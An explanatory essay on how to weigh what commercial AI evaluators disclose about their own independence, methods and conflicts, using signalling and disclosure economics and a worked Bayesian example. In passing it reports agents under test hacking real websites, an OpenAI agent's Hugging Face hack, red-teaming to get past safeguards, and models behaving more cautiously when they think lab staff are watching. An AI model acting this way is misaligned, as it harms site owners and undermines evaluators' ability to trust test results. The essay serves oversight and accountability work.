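# How to weigh what commercial AI assessors say about their own evaluations

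## Commercial AI assessors and what they disclose about themselves

Commercial AI assessors are firms that earn money by testing, auditing, certifying or ranking AI systems or the companies that develop them. The client is the organisation that commissions or pays for an assessment, and it is often also the system's developer. The people who rely on the result usually work for other organisations, such as a regulator deciding whether a product may go on sale, a bank choosing a supplier or a committee drafting a standard.

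When a paid assessor reports that an AI system passed, it also makes statements about itself, for instance that it is independent of the client or that its tests can't detect certain failures. Readers can rarely rerun the tests, so they rely heavily on these statements. Whether this reliance is justified depends partly on what the firm sells and who pays for it.

### What the firms sell

Much of the work is model testing, and much of that is red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find how it fails. Alice, an Israeli firm formerly called ActiveFence, does this for Anthropic, Google and Cohere. *Schwartz* (Dina, 2026), an article about the firm and its chief executive, describes how its researchers send a model malicious prompts and tasks before release and look for behaviour the developer did not intend. Gray Swan, a security company, also recruits the public. In October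 it relaunched its contest, with $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways past the safeguards of leading companies' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* sorts the company's outside work into independent evaluations, sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks, and reviews of OpenAI's own methods. An outsider could complete a methodology review without running any new tests, so "external testing" doesn't necessarily mean that an outsider tested the model.

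A governance audit checks whether a company has the policies, responsibilities and records that a management standard requires. A company can pass one even if its model fails badly, because the auditor may never have examined the model. A-LIGN, a cybersecurity and compliance firm, and BABL AI, an AI assurance firm, both work in this area. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN complains that the term "AI audit" has become so loaded that it is almost impossible to know what anyone means by it.

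Certification is newer for AI agents, which carry out chains of actions on their own. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025 with a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and a plan to combine certification with insurance. Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, told Fathom that agents are the hardest systems to test because they can encounter so many different situations. An outside auditor often has to test small components separately and then infer from the combined results that the agent is probably safe.

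Hiring-bias audits are much narrower. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission one every year from an independent auditor and to publish a summary. BABL AI also sells these audits. The audit consists mainly of dividing the rate at which the tool selects people from each sex and ethnic group by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 30% of one group and 40% of another, the ratio for the less-selected group is 0.75. Unlike most AI assessments, this calculation could be redone by anyone with the underlying counts.

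Vals AI and LMArena publish rankings of models. Vals AI scores models on tasks from law, banking, medicine and engineering, and LMArena ranks them by the votes of users who compare their answers. *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025) traces LMArena to a research project at Berkeley. Midha wrote it for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had just invested in LMArena and later led a funding round for Vals AI.

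### Legal form and payment

Older sources are unreliable on which assessors are commercial. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (hidden pursuit of aims that the developers did not intend), was a nonprofit project for most of its life but is now a for-profit company. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders and a stated public purpose its directors must weigh. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still described Apollo as a non-profit that same month, and two of the paper's many co-authors worked there.

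Apollo now has several sources of funding. It raised a seed round from investors, it continues to evaluate models for frontier AI companies, and philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. It is also building products, beginning with tools that monitor AI coding agents. The announcement doesn't break down the funding, so an outsider can't tell from it how much Apollo depends on each source.

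That mixture is fairly typical, but the payment models are easier to understand separately.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the assessor. The assessor then has a reason to keep the developer happy, because the developer will have another model to test in a few months. When the buyer pays, the incentive seems better, since a company about to install an AI system would want to know if it is bad. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation startup Humane Intelligence PBC, told Fathom about an automotive client that worried an AI assistant might distract drivers. The defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients. But a buyer that has already committed to a system may mostly want a document to show its regulator, and its interests then look much like the developer's.

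Investors can fund an assessor while its income from customers is still small. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) announced in August that Vals had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, and that its revenue had grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025. Among other products, Vals sells licences to private test data, which companies use to check their own models. A developer could therefore be a customer of Vals while Vals ranks its models.

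Donors fund the nonprofit assessors, including METR, which says it takes no funding from frontier labs. This avoids the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the labs, but may create others. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of mostly nonprofit assessors, have substantial ties to the AI industry through their donors and through staff who move between the assessors and the industry.

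Finally, the assessor may sell something else to the same market, which can bias its findings in either direction. Apollo aims its monitoring tools first at companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. It may also evaluate some of those companies' models, and it could go easy on a customer. A firm that sells protection against attacks has the opposite incentive, because alarming test results help sell the protection. So a reader who knows only that an assessor has a commercial interest can't tell which way to correct for it.

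An assessor of unreleased models also needs the developer's permission to see them, and Brundage and colleagues point out that fear of losing that access can discourage harsh findings even when no fee is involved. In Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says she has heard this from evaluators: "we want them to let us back in." This pressure applies to METR as much as to Alice.

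### Demand in autumn 2026

Bauer-Kahan was speaking during a rush to provide independent AI evaluation. Earlier in the year, AI agents being tested for hacking ability had attacked real business and government websites, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to independent evaluation. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. By September 18, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) was describing how established testing groups, startups and contractors were competing to become the industry's chosen evaluators.

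Governments added to the demand. In September California's governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, Lost Coast Outpost reported, and nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, for a first phase of embedded work, which OpenAI linked to its commitments under the White House Accord. Alice had raised $140 million from investors in August, and Vals also raised money that month.

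Few people have experience doing this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably had a few hundred full-time staff in total as of late 2025. They judged that assessors could not immediately meet demand if every frontier developer wanted the most thorough kind of audit. New entrants will probably fill much of the gap, and many will have no track record. Brown says clients already can't tell which firms can do the work.

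### Why outsiders can't check the result

Confidentiality is one obstacle. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, would not say which models his firm had tested for its named clients. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluations almost always happen under private contracts whose terms neither regulators nor the public can see, and that developers sometimes don't name their evaluators. The contract may also determine what the assessor can publish. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they were concerned about trade secrets.

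An assessor may keep its tests secret, sometimes for a good reason. If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score well because it has already seen the answers. Vals AI therefore keeps three sets of questions for most of its benchmarks: an open sample, a larger private set that it licenses to companies, and a test set that it shows to nobody and uses for every score it publishes. Outsiders can read the sample and judge whether its questions are sensible, but they can't reproduce the published scores or tell whether the secret test was made carefully.

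A reader who has the assessor's tests might still not have the same system. Developers update models often, occasionally in the middle of an evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues report that providers under heavy load sometimes substitute a weaker version without telling anyone. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If a buyer tests the product in December and gets a different result from the assessor's in October, the assessor may have been wrong, or the product may have changed.

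Few agreed standards define what "passed" means, so assessors often work out the criteria with the client. Chowdhury says she does this "a hundred percent of the time". This is a sensible way to test an unusual product, but the client may have helped decide what counts as passing, and two firms' passes may have little in common.

### Findings about the system and claims about the assessor

Suppose an assessor writes: "The agent refused 97 of 100 harmful requests. We own no shares in its developer. We did not test the agent with internet access." The first sentence is a finding about the agent. The other two describe the assessor and its work, and the reader has only the assessor's word for them.

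An assessor's financial independence and its accuracy are easy to confuse. A firm can miscount refusals even if it owns no shares in the developer, or count them correctly despite a large stake. What an assessor says about itself can only change how far a reader should believe the count, not how safe the agent is. Unless someone can check the share register, an unreliable firm can claim to own no shares as easily as a reliable one.

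A table of results sometimes includes both a finding and a claim about the method. Vals AI publishes a standard error with its scores, which estimates how much a score might change with a different sample of similar questions. For a benchmark that it runs once, Vals divides the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions by the square root of the number of questions. A model that gets 80% of 400 pass-or-fail questions right has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The standard error is part of the finding. Vals also warns that it doesn't include variation between prompts, random seeds or settings in which people use the model. That warning is a claim about the method, and it may matter more than the standard error to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

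### Four disclosures

From here on, "disclosure" means a statement an assessor makes about its own interests, methods, limits or record. Four kinds come up repeatedly in arguments over whom to trust.

A conflict-of-interest disclosure covers financial, career or personal ties that give the assessor a reason to favour one result. For example, an assessor can name its investors. Apollo listed the backers of its seed round. Alice named some of its new investors in August, but Dina notes that Bloomberg and the Israeli press reported two others, Samsung and the security company SentinelOne. SentinelOne sells to the same buyers as Alice. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is among the existing rules on such ties, but Bak-Coleman (2026) finds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers.

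A pre-registered limitation is a dated public statement of what an assessment will not be able to show, made before the results are known. On September 29, Apollo Research wrote that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In that incident, an OpenAI agent hacked a site where developers share AI models. Apollo's statement would have been a pre-registered limitation if it had appeared in a test plan before anyone ran the test, but Apollo made it after the incident. Apollo was also arguing for embedded assessment, a service it was about to provide to OpenAI.

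Negative results are findings unwelcome to the client or the assessor, including failures of the assessor's own method. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce, a nonprofit, published one in August. Its researchers kept the tasks the same but changed who the model believed it was talking to, and its behaviour changed too. The average effect was small, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI lab. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, acknowledged that this is a problem for people who test models professionally, saying, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

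A self-binding commitment makes an assessor's future misconduct harder or more damaging to the assessor. For example, when Apollo Research became a company, it reserved board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. At the time of the announcement, he held one of three board seats, and Apollo did not say that he could veto anything.

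## Estimating how much a disclosure should count

An assessor's published list of investors should raise a reader's trust only if reliable assessors, meaning those that find most serious flaws and report what they find, publish such lists more often than unreliable ones do. A careless firm that passes nearly everything may also publish one. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants, salesmen and product certifiers, and their work helps in guessing which disclosures separate good firms from bad ones.

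### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what employers can learn from an applicant's education when they can't observe ability before hiring. He argued that a signal distinguishes able applicants only if acquiring it is less of a burden for them than for everyone else, counting time and effort as well as money.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½, and doesn't change what anyone is worth. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*, so he is better off skipping it if *y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*/2, which is more than 1 if *y* is below 2. So if the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the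 more productive workers get the education, and the employer is right to pay them more.

Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 would cost the productive workers more, but the employer would learn nothing new. So a disclosure doesn't deserve more weight just because it was expensive. If any firm can buy a certificate of good practice for $50,000, having one shows only that the firm could spend the money. Letting an outside statistician recheck a random sample of test records might cost very little if the records are in order, but it could ruin a firm that made up its results.

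In Spence's model, an employer learns how good a worker is some time after hiring and can then correct any mistaken belief about education. Readers of AI assessments often can't make this kind of correction, because a missed flaw may never be found, or may be found only after the developer has replaced the model. A regulator could therefore trust a worthless signal for years. Spence also excluded people prominent enough in their market to build a reputation for accurate signals. An established assessor may well have such a reputation to protect, but most firms that entered the market in autumn 2026 don't, and reputation also depends on people discovering mistakes.

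### Cheap talk

"We are committed to rigorous, independent testing" takes no effort to write, and nobody can check it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still carry coarse information, with the sender in effect reporting a range that contains the truth. How much it conveys depends on how closely the two sides' interests match. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture notes, a sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same outcome, and nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

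For an intermediate case, suppose the quality of assessors' tests runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally common. Each assessor wants readers to think its tests are 10 points better than they are. (It doesn't want to exaggerate further, perhaps because it would then win work it can't do.) Assessors can call their tests "weak" or "strong", which readers understand to mean below 30 or above 30. Readers assume the middle of each range, so they take "weak" to mean 15 and "strong" to mean 65. An assessor at exactly 30 wants readers to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Assessors below 30 prefer "weak" and those above 30 prefer "strong", so the words keep their meanings. With three categories, they wouldn't. If assessors wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even two categories would lose their meanings, and everyone would say "strong".

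Commercial assessors competing for clients probably want to exaggerate by a lot, so their general claims of rigour should count for almost nothing, even when they are true.

Many disclosures are harder to fake than that. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to information that people can withhold but can't lie about. An assessor's statement that it owns no shares in a developer falls somewhere between, because the assessor can lie but someone might find out and sue. To place a statement on this continuum, a reader can ask who can check it and what would happen to the firm if it turned out to be false.

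### What to infer from silence

In the extreme case where lying is impossible, silence is informative. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are in it, and anyone can count them after the sale. If the seller labels the box "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers who expect buyers to reason this way will disclose the true number, even when it is low.

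Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts but can't misstate them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". If an assessor could easily state what share of its revenue comes from the developer but doesn't, a reader with this attitude would assume the share is large.

The argument needs strong conditions, though. Milgrom's buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back, but someone reading an assessment often can't, because a firm that has published no failures of its own methods may be hiding them or may never have looked for any. Confidentiality makes silence even harder to interpret. If the client has a contractual right to remove material from the public report, a gap may reflect the client's wishes more than the assessor's. Silence counts most against an assessor when someone has asked a specific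 question that the assessor must know the answer to and is free to answer.

An assessor can also mislead by choosing which true facts to publish. In a second version of his model, Milgrom limited how many facts the buyer could take in, and found that the salesman would report the most favourable ones. If an assessor has completed 20 projects and its brochure describes three, a sceptical reader should assume that the other 17 went no better than the worst of the three.

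Real people are less sceptical than this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran laboratory games in which a sender with private information chose whether to share it with a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too lenient about what was withheld, which gave senders good reason to withhold it. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct.

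Jin and colleagues found this leniency when receivers didn't get repeated feedback. Regulators and procurement officers may be warier than the players in a laboratory game, but they don't get much feedback on assessors either. According to a VoxEU column on the research, policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A simple precaution is to read every assessment with the same list of questions and write down the ones it leaves unanswered.

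### Why an honest certifier may still reveal little

An honest firm can profit from vagueness, so a vague certificate is not always a sign of dishonesty. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

Suppose products are worth between $0 and $100, with every value equally common, and buyers assume that any uncertified product is worthless. If the certifier publishes exact values, its most profitable fee is $50. Only the half of sellers whose products are worth more than that will pay, so it earns an average of $25 per seller. If it instead certifies every product as meeting a very low standard, buyers will pay $50, the average value, for any certified product. Every seller will then pay a fee of just under $50, since an uncertified product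 sells for nothing. The certifier earns nearly twice as much this way, even though it tells buyers almost nothing.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A rival could, for example, attract the sellers of the best products by offering to publish exact values. But competition may not have this effect if sellers control the test. According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. AI developers often choose their assessor and negotiate what it will test, so this result may fit them better than Lizzeri's.

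Household products show the same pattern. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratory, which certifies products as pass or fail, typically keeps the exact results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the actual consumption.

AI certifiers may have to reveal somewhat more than Lizzeri's monopolist. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers choose how good to make their products, a certifier has to reveal information to give them an incentive to invest. AI developers choose how much to spend on safety, and a certificate that looked the same for a barely adequate system and an excellent one would give them no reason to spend more than the minimum.

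A pass reported without details is weak evidence of whether the assessor is honest, because honest and dishonest firms both have commercial reasons to report one. The missing details might also have exposed a weak test.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on these comparisons. It is the chance that a reliable assessor would make a particular disclosure, divided by the chance that an unreliable one would:

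likelihood ratio = P(disclosure | reliable) ÷ P(disclosure | unreliable)

A ratio of 1 means that the disclosure should change nothing. Milgrom likewise defines news as neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is.

Updating is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Bayes' theorem then becomes a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

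Suppose a regulator thinks an assessor has a 50% chance of being reliable, which is odds of 1. The assessor then publishes a boilerplate statement about its independence. If 90% of reliable assessors and 75% of unreliable ones publish similar statements, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives new odds of 1.2, which is a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55%.

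Suppose instead that the assessor lets outsiders recheck its records, and that 40% of reliable assessors do this but only 10% of unreliable ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, the new odds are 4 to 1, and the chance that the assessor is reliable rises to 80%. A reader can then multiply the odds by the ratios for further disclosures, but only after allowing for any overlap between the disclosures.

We can use the same percentages to estimate how much silence should count. If the boilerplate is missing, the ratio is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4, and the chance that the assessor is reliable falls to 29%. If the assessor hasn't opened its records, the ratio is 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67, and the chance falls only to 40%. So the absence of a routine statement can be quite informative even when its presence is nearly worthless. Even unreliable firms usually include the boilerplate, so leaving it out is unusual,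 while many good firms keep their records closed.

### From the assessor to the AI system

The regulator ultimately cares whether the system is safe. Suppose 20% of systems have a serious flaw. A reliable assessor misses 10% of these flaws and an unreliable one misses 70%. Both wrongly fail 5% of sound systems.

Out of 1,000 systems, 800 are sound, and 760 of those pass whether the assessor is reliable or unreliable. Of the 200 flawed systems, a reliable assessor passes 20 and an unreliable one passes 140. If the assessor is equally likely to be either, 80 flawed systems pass on average, so a passing system has a serious flaw with probability 80/840, or about 9.5%. A different probability that the assessor is reliable would change the 80 but not the 760.

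| What the regulator has seen | Likelihood ratio | Chance the assessor is reliable | Chance of a serious flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence about disclosures | none | 50% | 9.5% |
| Boilerplate statement | 1.2 | 55% | 8.9% |
| Records open to outsiders | 4 | 80% | 5.5% |
| Boilerplate missing | 0.4 | 29% | 12.2% |
| Records closed | 0.67 | 40% | 10.8% |

Even a perfect disclosure has a limited effect. If the regulator knew that the assessor was reliable, the chance of a flaw after a pass would still be 2.6%. If it knew that the assessor was unreliable, the chance would be 15.6%, which is lower than the 20% chance without any test.

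Whether these differences matter depends on the decision. Suppose that approving a flawed system would do 15 times as much harm as approving a sound one would do good. The regulator should then approve only if the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 16, or 6.25%. That chance is well above the threshold with the boilerplate but below it with the open records. After a failed test, the disclosure hardly matters, because the chance of a flaw would be 75% without it and 80% with the open records, and the regulator would refuse approval in both cases.

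A pass is slight evidence that the assessor is unreliable, because unreliable assessors pass more systems (900 in 1,000, against 780 for reliable ones). Averaging 2.6% and 15.6% gives 9.1%, which misses this effect. Counting the systems, as above, includes it. The calculation assumes that the assessor's choice to disclose didn't depend on the test result. If the assessor opens its records only when a test has gone smoothly, a single likelihood ratio won't describe what the disclosure means.

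### Where the numbers could come from

Every input in this example is invented, including the 50% starting point, the shares of assessors that make each disclosure, the share of flawed systems, the error rates and the relative harm of a bad approval.

The rate at which an assessor misses flaws is probably the most practical to measure. A government institute could plant known flaws in test systems, give the systems to assessors without saying which had flaws, and count how many each assessor found. This would take many systems, because an assessor that missed one planted flaw out of ten could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The planted flaws might also be easier to find than natural ones. The institute could include some sound systems to estimate how often assessors wrongly fail them, though it is hard to be sure that any complex AI system is sound.

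To estimate how common serious flaws are, the institute could retest a random sample of products much more thoroughly than usual. Incident reports would help, but they leave out flaws that nobody has noticed. The share of assessors that did well on the planted flaws could replace the 50% starting point.

Likelihood ratios are harder to estimate. Researchers would have to record what many assessors disclosed, measure their reliability separately, and compare how often reliable and unreliable assessors made each disclosure. If eight of 20 reliable assessors and two of 20 unreliable ones had opened their records, the estimated ratio would be 4, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 17. The true ratio could also change, because unreliable firms will copy a disclosure if readers start to reward it, and a rule that makes everyone disclose can remove the difference between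 the groups.

Until someone collects such data, it makes sense to work backwards from the decision. In the example, open records would bring the chance of a flaw below 6.25% only if their likelihood ratio were at least 2.9. The regulator therefore has to judge whether reliable assessors are at least about three times as likely as unreliable ones to open their records, but it doesn't need the exact ratio. That is still a judgement, but people can argue about it with evidence, and a regulator that finds a threefold difference implausible should ask for more testing.

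### Honesty and competence

The example so far has treated reliability as a single quality, but an assessor can be unreliable because it lies or because its tests are poor. Disclosures are often much better evidence of honesty than of competence. The nonprofit Transluce was candid in reporting that models adjust their behaviour to the supposed user, but reporting this problem didn't give the field a test that avoids it.

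Spence noticed a similar limit with education. A signal may be easier to acquire for people with one kind of ability but no easier for people with another, so the same signal can be useful for some jobs and useless for others. Opening records to outsiders is easy for an honest firm, even if its tests are bad.

This can change the decision. Suppose the 50% starting point came from a 62.5% chance that the assessor is honest and an 80% chance that it is competent, and that the two are independent. Suppose also that an honest assessor is four times as likely as a dishonest one to open its records, and that competence makes no difference to whether it does. Open records then raise the chance that the assessor is honest to 87%. Multiplying by 80% gives about a 70% chance that it is reliable, compared with 80% in the earlier calculation. The chance of a flaw after a pass is now 6.9%, above the regulator's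 limit. Even complete proof of honesty could raise the chance of reliability only to 80%.

Evidence of competence has to come from elsewhere, such as results on planted flaws. A warranty could also help. Grossman suggested warranties for cases where a seller can't prove quality directly but everyone can see later whether the product failed. Suppose an assessor promises to pay $1 million if a system it passed turns out to have a serious flaw. With the error rates above, and if every flaw eventually surfaces, the promise would cost a reliable assessor an average of about $26,000 per pass and an unreliable one about $156,000. If the warranty brings in $100,000 of extra business per pass, only the reliable assessor profits from offering it.

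However, if only a third of flaws ever surface, the unreliable assessor's expected cost falls to about $52,000, and it can profitably offer the same warranty. An incompetent firm may also not know that it is incompetent. If it believes its tests miss only 10% of flaws, it will expect the warranty to cost little and offer it in good faith.

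## Checking the disclosure of conflicts of interest

Anthropic describes Accenture's work for it as independent evaluation, although Anthropic pays for that work and the two companies also do business together. The nonprofit METR took no fee for its November report on Anthropic, which also has "Independent" in its title. Since the word can describe both arrangements, a reader needs to know which ties each assessor has.

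### What a usable disclosure contains

Official guidance on disclosing conflicts of interest can lack detail. The entry on conflicts in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's list of minimum disclosures, tells evaluators only to signal any potential ones. An assessor could comply with a sentence too vague to be useful. The invented statements in this table show how much more a reader learns from a specific answer.

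| Subject | Vague statement | Usable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | "We received compensation." | "The developer paid us $400,000, which was 16% of our revenue last year." |
| Equity | "We have no material holdings." | "Neither the firm nor anyone on the team owns shares in the developer or its main competitors." |
| Investors | "Leading funds back us." | "One fund owns 12% of our firm and 3% of the developer." |
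| Other services | "We work across the industry." | "We also sold the developer $90,000 of monitoring software this year." |
| Employment | "Nobody on the team works for the developer." | "One of our five testers left the developer in March, and another has applied for a job there." |
| Family and friends | "We know of no personal conflicts." | "The lead tester's brother works in the developer's sales department." |
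| Future access | "We hope to continue this partnership." | "The developer can refuse to let us test its next model and needn't give a reason." |
| Period covered | (no dates) | "These answers cover the four years up to publication." |

The fee matters mainly as a share of revenue. A firm that earns $2.5 million a year might have to lay people off if it lost a client that paid it $400,000. The same client would bring in 0.04% of revenue at a firm that earns $1 billion.

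Payments in kind are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) counts subsidised use of the company's models as compensation, which OpenAI offers to all its outside assessors and some decline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but did receive free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation's staff will work inside OpenAI, and neither they nor the organisation are taking payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Computing credits are probably a weaker incentive than a fee, since an assessor can't pay salaries with them, but they still belong in the disclosure.

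Some assessors may not be free to answer every question in the table. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the terms of the agreement. An assessor that signed a contract with this clause might need OpenAI's permission to reveal its fee, so a missing figure would be only weak evidence against the assessor.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's page *Governance*, which also states that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio, a nonprofit member that tests models for biological risks, says it helped develop the standard. So assessors wrote the rules by which they want readers to judge them. That isn't unusual in a new field, but it is a reason to read the rules closely.

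Bak-Coleman, who criticises AEF-1, quotes its main provisions on conflicts. Under section 2.2, the system provider (normally the developer) must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Under section 2.4, the evaluator must have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Items under that section require it to disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator, and to state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

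SecureBio describes how it follows these provisions. It asks some for-profit clients to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no funding from others, and reports which arrangement applied. It never accepts money that depends on the result or lets a developer control its research.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, sets stricter terms for embedded assessors. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the heads of two commercial assessors, Vals AI and Humane Intelligence PBC. They want embedded assessors to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, and they would exclude some organisations altogether. They say frontier AI companies should not own or govern the assessor or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The letter sets no threshold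 for "significant", so a regulator that copied the wording would have to supply one.

The ban on pay that depends on an evaluation's results is the easiest of these terms to accept, and OpenAI already promises it. But it removes only the crudest incentive to favor the developer, because the assessor still wants next year's contract.

### Testing the criticisms against the text

In November, Bak-Coleman published an article on the industry ties of the Forum's members. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1, and on December 3 he published a list of gaps in AEF-1.

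He is right about the employment question. Because of the word "simultaneously", someone who resigned from the developer last week, just finished consulting there or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Journals usually ask about a longer period. PNAS, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman describes a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model.

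The general condition in section 2.4 narrows this gap. A pending job offer is a potential conflict, so an evaluator that hid one would arguably breach the standard even though no question covers offers. But the evaluator decides what is relevant, and a regulator who compares 20 completed checklists may see only 20 "no" answers. A question about the past four years and any current job talks would fix most of this problem.

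Bak-Coleman's reading of section 2.2 is also accurate. The section covers only control by the provider, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching it. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held, but a company can also gain control through a loan or a very large contract, and then the reader depends on the general condition again. In medicine, two American heart associations have rules that compromise between disclosure and exclusion. A guideline panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

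Personal ties are harder to write rules for. To test the checklist, Bak-Coleman invented a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and then evaluates the company while she offers him a job there. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question would catch any of this. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but points out that an accountant would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest after living with or dating the people being audited. Many of the few people who can do this work know each other, so a rule that strict might exclude much of the field. A regulator could instead keep people with close ties out of the final judgement.

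Assessors also have ties to one another. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani also signed the September letter as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies agents. Agreement between two assessors is weaker confirmation if the same people advise both, though the overlap doesn't make either assessor's findings wrong.

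The last main criticism, from Bak-Coleman, argues that AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.4 might cover such a stake, but only if the evaluator knows about it and considers it relevant. In his earlier article, he anticipated the reply that some donors had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. He answered that the public would still have reason to doubt the assessors' independence, whatever any individual intended. That is mainly an argument about legitimacy. To judge whether a donor's holdings made a finding less accurate, a reader would need to know how large the holdings were and how much of the assessor's budget the donor provided.

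The same questions apply to investors in commercial assessors, who have a more direct interest in profit. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has invested in the model developers Mistral and xAI and in the assessors LMArena and Vals AI.

### Goodfire, Accenture and METR

Goodfire sells a platform for studying what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named it as one of four embedded assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Under the September letter, a small stake would probably not count as owning or governing the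 firm.

Goodfire also has a reason to please OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings. A disclosure that mentioned only Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would suggest a bias against OpenAI, when Goodfire may have a stronger incentive to favor it. Goodfire should state the size of Anthropic's stake, what OpenAI is paying and whether any sale talks continue.

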